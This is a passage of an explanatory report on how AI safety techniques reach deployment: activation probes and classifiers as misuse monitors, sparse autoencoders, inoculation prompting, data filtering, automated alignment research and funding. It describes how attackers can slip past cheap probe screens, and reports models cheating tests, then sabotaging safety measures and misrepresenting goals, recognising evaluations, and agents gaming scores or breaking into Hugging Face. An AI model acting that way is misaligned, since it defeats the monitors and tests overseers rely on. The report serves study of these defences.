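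No layer can add information about the picture, so Alain and Bengio concluded that the layers rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They also pointed out that a probe could predict labels the network had never learned to produce. Safety monitors depend on this, because a probe can flag harmful requests if a chatbot's activations already separate them from harmless ones, even if nobody trained the chatbot to announce that a request is harmful. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, which matters for explaining the model but not for giving a warning.

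### What a full classifier costs

The alternative is to have a second language model check the traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such a system at Anthropic against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but it added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

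A cheap first check can remove most of that cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculated the cost of a two-stage system as

total cost = first stage + share forwarded × second stage

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year running its model, and a full classifier on every request adds 20 per cent, or $20 million. If a probe that costs $100,000 a year screens every request and forwards 5 per cent to the classifier, the classifier costs $1 million and the total is $1.1 million, or about 1 per cent of running costs.

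The two-stage design works this well only if the first stage costs almost nothing. If the company used a small language model for the first stage that cost a third as much as the full classifier, it would pay $6.7 million for that stage and $1 million for the second. With a probe as the first stage, nearly all the remaining cost depends on the share of requests it forwards.

The saving has a drawback, because 95 per cent of the traffic no longer reaches the full classifier. An attacker who finds a wording that the probe scores as harmless can avoid the stronger check. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised this problem but had not yet tested their probes against people trying to fool them.

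### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that a plain linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens in a request, fails on long inputs. For example, if a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 4 per token and the surrounding text scores −1 per token, the average over a 300-token request is 0.67, which gives a probability of 0.66. In a 100,000-token request, such as a large body of code, the average drops to −0.995 and the probability to 0.27.

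They replaced the overall average with the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. In the example, that highest average is 4 and the probability is 0.98, however long the request is. But a longer text offers more chances for a harmless stretch to score high. One of their designs caught every attack hidden in a long prompt but wrongly flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. The design they chose reduces such errors by also learning which tokens in each stretch deserve the most weight.

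The table gives error rates in per cent for that probe, two probes with earlier designs and two language models prompted to act as classifiers.

| Classifier | Overall error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Missed attacks disguised by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 20.65 |
| Chosen probe | 2.64 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 |
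| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 55.41 | 0.2 | 41.76 |
| Plain linear probe | 6.18 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 8.63 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 14.15 |

The overall error weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and customers dislike being refused. A probe with an overall error of 2.64 per cent can therefore miss two-fifths of the attacks that another model has rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Kramár and colleagues said that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

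The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The researchers also tried a two-stage system that sends only uncertain requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the uncertainty ranges for the error rates overlap, so the gain in accuracy is far less certain than the cost saving.

Kramár and colleagues wrote that their results had informed the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes" in the versions of Gemini that people use. This puts probes on the top step of the adoption scale, though the statement does not specify which design Google runs or on how much of its traffic. The seven researchers thanked fifteen colleagues for adding probes to Gemini, which outsiders could not have done because it required access to Google's production systems.

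Outsiders supplied some of the ideas. Kramár and colleagues credited the ten-token averages to a 2025 paper by Alex McKenzie's group, which worked outside the large developers. They credited the learned weighting to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Joshua Engels worked on both that paper and the Gemini one. He and Subhash Kantamneni had done the earlier research under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in the MATS mentoring programme, according to their *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*. The idea thus reached the company along with one of its inventors, much as RLHF spread when researchers moved between laboratories.

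### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's classifiers in steps and measured each version. They first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its request. This classifier was harder to evade but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller language model in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller model with a linear probe.

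| System | Computing, relative to the first generation | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model first, then classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The formula for computing use accounts for the last step. The small model used about a third as much computing as the full classifier and forwarded about 10 per cent of traffic, so the pair used 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the full classifier's computing. The probe uses almost none and forwards 5.5 per cent, for a total of about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic put the final system's computing use at roughly 1 per cent of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, down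 from 23.7 per cent.

Anthropic's probe takes input from every layer of the model and has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. The training labels, however, apply to whole conversations. A conversation may open harmlessly and turn dangerous later, and ordinary training would push the probe to score such openings at about one half. Anthropic therefore let the highest-scoring tokens dominate the training penalty, so that the probe can rate an opening as harmless without being penalised for what follows.

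For the requests it forwards, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, while two language models trained on the same data make more similar mistakes.

The evidence that the cheaper system is also safer is weaker than it appears from the table. Testers found one serious weakness in some 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. At the first generation's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four, but there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also advertised an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study to 0.05 per cent. Compared with the first-generation system in its own table, the drop is about a third.

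Anthropic's statements about how it used the probe differ. Its blog post refers to "one month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic". The paper calls the same month, December 2025, a "shadow deployment", which usually means a system runs on real requests and records its decisions without acting on them. The paper also says the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", which could describe the experiment or the product. On the strictest reading, Anthropic had tested the probe on live traffic by January 2026 but had not clearly stated that customers' answers depended on it. Google's statement is clearer, though less detailed.

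Anthropic's post presents the probes as a product of its own interpretability research, while the paper cites Alain and Bengio. Both attributions are fair. In the ten years between Alain and Bengio's probes and the Claude monitor, many groups inside and outside companies published improvements to the method, so the result can't be credited to any single grant or project. For example, Google tested a moving-average probe that Anthropic had published, found that it raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and published a replacement.

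### Sparse autoencoders and the cheaper rival

A linear probe needs labelled examples of the thing it is meant to find. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to reveal what a model represents without anyone specifying it beforehand. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero at any moment, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Researchers can name a feature, for example "French" or "cooking", by looking at the texts that activate it.

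Training minimises the sum of the rebuilding error and a penalty on the features in use:

loss = error + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

Suppose two features, "French" at strength 3 and "cooking" at strength 2, rebuild the activations for a French recipe with an error of 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 1. Ten features of strength 1.5 might reduce the error to 0.1, but the loss would be 0.1 + 0.1 × (10 × 1.5) = 1.6. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the shorter description, which a person can read.

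Academic researchers were applying dictionary learning, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, to language by 2018. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, then working outside the large companies, and a team at Anthropic separately showed that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in language models. Cunningham later joined Anthropic, where he led the design of the probes in the 2026 classifier.

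Google DeepMind also worked on sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests unlike those in the training data. The sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which the team said worked very well and took little compute. Partly because of this result and partly because of related work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

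Kantamneni and colleagues, some of whom were also on that team, reached a similar conclusion in wider tests. Simple methods matched sparse autoencoders even at tasks that had seemed to suit the autoencoders, such as spotting faulty data. This is probably because an autoencoder learns to rebuild activations in general, and its features miss anything it fails to rebuild, whereas a linear probe works on the original activations and learns from labels for the exact task. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that, in an artificial setting with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

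These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find something researchers can already define. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2026 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Monitoring for weapons requests means detecting a concept that is already defined, while safety testing a new model can involve discovering unexpected ones.

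Anthropic used interpretability methods to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better because of it. ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a review by a policy group, reports that the model said it was being evaluated in 58 per cent of one outside tester's scenarios, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. To find the internal representations behind this, Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to identify features that had become stronger during fine-tuning, including some for fake or suspicious content, according to the model's system card. Suppressing such representations made the model misbehave more often in some tests.

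The released model does not need a sparse autoencoder to run, so this use counts as "in testing only" on the adoption scale. Two well-funded companies had the staff, computing and model access to turn sparse autoencoders into monitors. At Google DeepMind, the obstacle was a rival method that worked better and cost less, and a bridge grant would not have changed that.

### Inoculation prompting

Two other techniques change how a developer trains the model rather than monitor it afterwards. Inoculation prompting deals with training data that rewards bad behaviour. For example, a model learning to write code may find that it can pass the automatic tests by cheating. ARI describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat this way also tried to sabotage safety measures and misrepresented its own goals. To address this, the developer adds an instruction during training that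 permits the cheating, then leaves it out when people use the model.

The effect makes sense in terms of the training penalty. Suppose a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1 per cent. Training it on that answer incurs a penalty of −log 0.01, or 4.6, and changes the model a good deal. If an instruction to cheat first raises the probability to 50 per cent, the penalty is only 0.7, so the model has less to learn, and what it learns is closer to cheating when told to than to cheating in general.

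Daniel Tan and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Center on Long-Term Risk, published the technique in October 2025. In one of their tests, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once they removed the instruction. A second group, which included Anthropic staff, published the same idea that month.

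In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a single line permitting the cheating reduced the resulting misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also said it had been using inoculation prompting to train its production Claude models, which puts the technique on the top step within weeks of its publication. The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic simply copied the outside paper, since its staff were already working on the idea. The speed has more to do with how easy the technique is to adopt, because a developer only has to add one sentence to a training process it already runs.

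### Removing dangerous material before training

Filtering pretraining data is probably a harder case, because a developer that gets it wrong may have to repeat its most expensive training run. Developers filter out documents about making biological weapons, for example, so that the model never learns the material. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its monitors and fine-tune away its refusals.

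Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove information about biological threats. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute ran the project with academic partners. The models still lacked the removed knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. Its main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, such as web search results.

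AI developers were also filtering pretraining data. In August 2025, the month *Deep Ignorance* appeared, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models and stated in their model card that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The same month, Anthropic published an experiment in which filtering cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons by a third, but it did not claim in that post that any Claude model relied on filtering.

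OpenAI's statement puts data filtering on the top step, but its filter predates the outside study, *Deep Ignorance*, and so cannot have come from it. *Deep Ignorance* measured how well filtering resists someone determined to undo it, and OpenAI had published no such measurement. This evidence could persuade other makers of open-weight models to filter, and regulators to expect it.

### Automated researchers and 28 human ones

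People did the slow work of turning the techniques above from ideas into working systems. Anthropic has begun to test whether AI agents can do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, such as deception, flattering the user and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They surveyed the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results.

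The score on each test was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model's pass rate from 40 to 70 per cent through training achieved half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the scores from several tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. Scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.25, compared with an ordinary average of 0.37, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. An agent therefore could not score well by improving on one test and neglecting the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

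For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger than the originals, which were small, with 2 to 7 billion weights.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warned against a direct comparison, because the people submitted one proposal and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky results. A fairer comparison would give the human researchers the same chips, the same feedback and two days.

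The agents were still much cheaper per hour than the people, not counting the chips. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the released model's 72 per cent. Anthropic did not say it had used any of these methods in a released model.

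### Does automation replace outside ideas or speed them up?

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did equally well, which suggests that the agents do not need outside ideas. A company that can test 150 methods in two days has less reason to look for an outsider's untested suggestion or spend time judging it.

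But the agents took most of their ideas from published research. For power-seeking, 95 per cent of their methods used preference training, mostly Stanford's DPO. For flattery, 98 per cent built on one published approach. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a single run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The drop may understate how much the agents relied on earlier work, because they could presumably still draw on papers in their underlying model's training data. In the comparison of starting points, the agents in both sets of runs had read the same literature, so the comparison shows only that they didn't need a person to pick a direction.

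Automation could help outside ideas by making them easier to try. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that the company had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. An outsider's paper has to compete for those people's time. If an agent can implement the method in an afternoon for a few dollars, the company can find out whether it works without assigning a researcher to it, which removes much of the information gap. Outsiders can use the same tools, because Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* announced that the code was freely available, but they still need models worth testing.

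Google DeepMind had a similar experience, but its account puts more emphasis on the work left to people. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best performance the researchers thought possible, and found a method similar to one they had invented. People had to build the scoring system and repair it when the search exploited its flaws. In a related task, the scoring system counted a missing reply as a success, so the search produced attacks long enough to crash the server.

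Both projects had a numerical score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued that much safety research has no such score, and that people judge its results by criteria that are hard to state or check. They argued that agents could then produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a company could release an unsafe model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accepted that their findings may not extend to such problems. Even on problems with measurable results, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

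Outside researchers may therefore contribute more by defining a fault and building a good test for it than by proposing another way to reduce a fault companies can already measure. The agents in Anthropic's main experiments relied on public tests, and Chen and colleagues listed the lack of tests for some faults as one of the main obstacles to extending their method. A new test is also easier for a company to adopt than a new training method, because the company can run the test on a finished model.

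## Money, papers, people and access in AI safety research, 2025 to 2026

A valley of death in AI safety would mean plentiful grants for early research, plentiful company money for deployment, and little money for the work in between. Funders do not publish their spending by stage, so nobody can plot funding across the stages. Their figures show that total funding grew very quickly in 2025 and 2026, and the largest funder says a shortage of staff limits its grants.

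### Grants from foundations and governments

That funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

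Manifund, a small online funding platform, maintains the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers thirteen funders. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | 100 |
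| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The totals are rough, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's funds, which also pay for other work. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that includes its giving to animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Even if the true total for 2026 were half as large, it would still be well above 2025's.

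Governments give less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million after new backers joined, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project. More than 800 teams applied, 101 reached the shortlist and 60 won grants. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project, along with dedicated computing power.

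The average grant is uncertain. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from February 2026, described the £27 million as money that would become available, with a second round to follow. The fund's own page, from the UK AI Security Institute, allocates the whole sum to the first round, which would make the average about £450,000.

Beginners can get money too. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, an average of about $7,200, and it decides on its fastest grants in five days. But not every good proposal gets funded. In an open call, grantmaking.ai, a new project at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581, so at least 58 endorsed proposals got nothing from that round.

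### A shortage of people to give the money away

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 forum post recruiting staff for Coefficient Giving, argued that philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years but had very few advisers to find and check projects. It estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually go unspent for another year.

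A commenter who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including Apollo Research and METR, which test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, and asked why they weren't fully funded if money was available. The recruiter answered that some groups wanted to depend less on one donor, and money from other donors was scarcer. Others could put more money to use, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Some had only recently found ways to spend more, or were waiting for a review that nobody had time to do.

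Only the last two reasons are staff shortages. The first is a shortage of independent money, and the second is a judgement about value that the commenter might not share. Employers also have a reason to stress in job advertisements how badly they need applicants. Still, Coefficient Giving repeated in September that staff time was the main constraint, even after it had reduced the approval needed for a typical grant to one person besides the investigator. This constraint resembles the information gap that Sohl found among angel investors.

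### Money for tests at full scale

The bulletin lists no programme reserved for testing whether a technique that works on a small model also works on one the size of a frontier model. Some large grants could pay for such tests. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. It also encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets and competitive salaries. FAR.AI, another independent research group, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025.

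In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. One Alignment Project grant will let Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford test a more predictable training algorithm at what the institute calls "meaningful scale". The US research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. That would pay for a serious experiment on an open-weight model but not a frontier pretraining run.

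Developers pay for some outside work. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023, but the fund made its last known grants in December 2025 and appears to be winding down. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year for each company, with no breakdown between research, testing and engineering.

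The most important figures are missing. Funders don't report how much of their money pays for tests on large models, or how many of the projects they fund approach a developer. There is also no figure for what developers spend on turning outsiders' ideas into working parts of a product. Branscomb and Auerswald faced the same problem with American industry in 1998, and had to guess. The available evidence suggests that the problem isn't simply a lack of money, since a group with Redwood's budget can afford experiments that a university team could not, but smaller groups may still be short of funds.

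### What companies and universities publish

Published papers are another measure of where the effort goes. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers kept papers containing words such as "safety", "bias" or "testing", which roughly halved the set. They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out most of the remaining papers, leaving 1,178 on safety and reliability. The model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

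The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper. Counted this way, universities produced 438 safety papers, about an eighth of their output, and companies produced 255, about a sixth of theirs. Companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, the training that makes a model follow people's intentions. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias.

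Few papers from either group studied what happens after a model is released. A separate keyword search for sensitive topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion matched 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers. Only four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering practices, which include the monitors that Google and Anthropic now attach to their models. Strauss and colleagues think this is partly because companies gain little from publishing their products' faults and partly because outsiders cannot see the logs. They also found that companies and universities wrote surprisingly few papers together, although researchers often move between them.

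Their method has several weaknesses. The collection is missing the main InstructGPT paper, which has some 13,000 citations. The study is inconsistent about which OpenAI model classified the papers, and its description of the method includes no error rate. Each paper could have only one category, so the model put several papers about chatbots that flatter their users under alignment, although the study counts flattery as a risk of deployed products. The study also leaves out Redwood, FAR.AI and the government institutes, so it misses a good deal of external research. The researchers run a project that campaigns for more disclosure, which is also their main recommendation.

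Even a perfect count of papers would be a poor measure of the middle stage, because engineers who adapt a published technique to a company's model may publish nothing about it. Companies could be doing a lot of this work even if few papers describe it. The study noted a drop in publications between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cited reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

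### Does safety research need frontier models?

AI companies have long argued that outside researchers are at a disadvantage because the important safety work requires the most capable models. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that this belief was a major reason it existed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Critics on AI safety forums answer that theory and older models are enough for most safety research, and that the argument gives companies an excuse to build more powerful systems.

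If safety research requires frontier models, results should appear soon after each new capability and come mostly from frontier developers working on their own closed models. If it doesn't, many important results should come from universities and non-profits working on open-weight models that may be years behind the frontier.

One participant in the forum debate checked these predictions in 2026 against 477 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, using a language model to score how much each central result depended on frontier capabilities. Only 13 (2.7 per cent) needed a frontier model. Another 64 per cent used weaker models or none, and in the remaining third stronger models improved the work but were not essential. Among the most cited quarter, the share that needed a frontier model was 7.3 per cent. Research on controlling and monitoring models needed frontier models most often, in 9 per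 cent of cases, while interpretability depended on them very little.

The scores are approximate. The participant checked ten by hand and agreed with five. The other five differed by one step on a four-step scale, and none of the disagreements concerned frontier dependence. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably highest.

These scores measure whether researchers could demonstrate an idea, which is the proof of concept stage in Branscomb and Auerswald's model, but not whether anyone could finish developing it elsewhere. DPO, for example, worked on Stanford's small models, but Meta had to modify it for Llama 3. The critics in the forum debate can therefore be right about invention while the companies are right about early-stage technology development.

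### Models, computing and a contact inside

Open-weight models give outside researchers some of the access they lack at AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones, a short delay compared with the fourteen months between the DPO paper and Meta's report of using the method. An outsider with enough computing power can therefore test a training method or a monitor on a model nearly as capable as those the companies sell, but can't learn how the technique interacts with a particular company's training process, or how often it would wrongly refuse requests from that company's customers.

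For those questions, outsiders need the company's cooperation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in 2026 that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. Several groups often shared one connection with a usage limit, so they ran out of requests before they could finish a large test. Better tests also cost more. One testing company, asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, said it would have to buy information about unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments bid up the price.

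Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short testing periods, the limited connections and the expensive tests. More money would solve only the last of these. Chan was talking about people who evaluate models. Someone who wants a company to try a new safety technique is in a weaker position, because the company gets no test report in return and has to spend its own engineers' time.

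An employee who knows the outsider's work can make the introduction. Developers can create such contacts through fellowships that pay outside researchers to work with their staff for a time. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, Anthropic's fellowship pays $2,100 a week and the company hires more than 40 per cent of the fellows full-time. The wiki is unofficial, so both figures need confirmation. If they are roughly right, the programme spreads ideas mostly by hiring the people who have them. That fits how RLHF and the Gemini probes reached products, but the hiring also takes researchers away from the groups that philanthropists are paying to expand.

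Contact with outsiders can be risky for lab employees. OpenAI dismissed three staff members in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, but employees who believe Balesni and Korbak have a reason not to answer outsiders' emails.

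### What became of the pledges to embed evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The incident strengthened the argument for giving outside evaluators access earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. It added that some of the worst risks come from a company's internal use of a model and depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It therefore recommended giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

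On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed evaluators on these terms, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Later that month the large American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, in which they promised, among other things, to work with external auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not influence decisions.

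Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

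OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of groups but judged that the terms fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Within about two months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had given outsiders more access than before, but only Anthropic claimed to be giving the access that both had promised.

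Philanthropy had a part in this. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, and still finances it (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Years of grants had built an organisation that a developer would trust in an emergency. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying to buy access more directly, with a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers, but nobody can win it unless the developers agree.

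Embedded evaluators could help companies adopt outside techniques, although that isn't their job. They can see which risks a company's monitors don't cover, which is what an outside inventor most needs to know. If they publish those gaps, researchers can work on a problem the company has. But an evaluator that promoted its own technique would be judging its own work, so other people would probably have to supply the fixes.

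### The three-stage condition for a safety technique

In Ford and colleagues' model, investors continue with a publicly funded invention only if its private value covers the remaining costs, after adjusting for the chance of failure. The same reasoning applies to a developer that reads a paper about a safety technique. All the numbers that follow are invented.

A grant has paid for the research. The developer must now spend $2 million testing the technique on its own model, with an even chance of success, and then $4 million building it into the product, which works four times in five. It pays from its own cash, so interest can be ignored. Its gain, G, might come from happier customers, fewer incidents or avoided fines. The product harm, H, includes slower answers, extra computing and lost customers. The developer continues if

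G − H > I₃ / P₃ + I₂ / (P₂P₃)

The right-hand side is 4 / 0.8 + 2 / 0.4, or $10 million. Suppose that each of the four techniques below is worth $60 million to society after subtracting any harm to the product. The other figures are in millions of dollars.

| Invented technique | Gain to the developer | Product harm | Net private value | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes answers more useful | 40 | 5 | 35 | Continues |
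| Monitor that is cheap to run | 18 | 3 | 15 | Continues |
| Monitor that is expensive to run | 18 | 10 | 8 | Stops |
| Hidden mark in the text | 2 | 12 | −10 | Stops |

Society would want all four, because 60 is far above 10. Two stop when the grant ends, and in this sense AI safety has a valley of death.

A bridge grant for full-scale tests could save a project like the expensive monitor. The monitor's expected return to the developer is 0.4 × 8, or $3.2 million, and its expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 4, or $4 million. A grant slightly above $0.8 million would therefore persuade the developer to continue, for an expected gain to society of $20 million.

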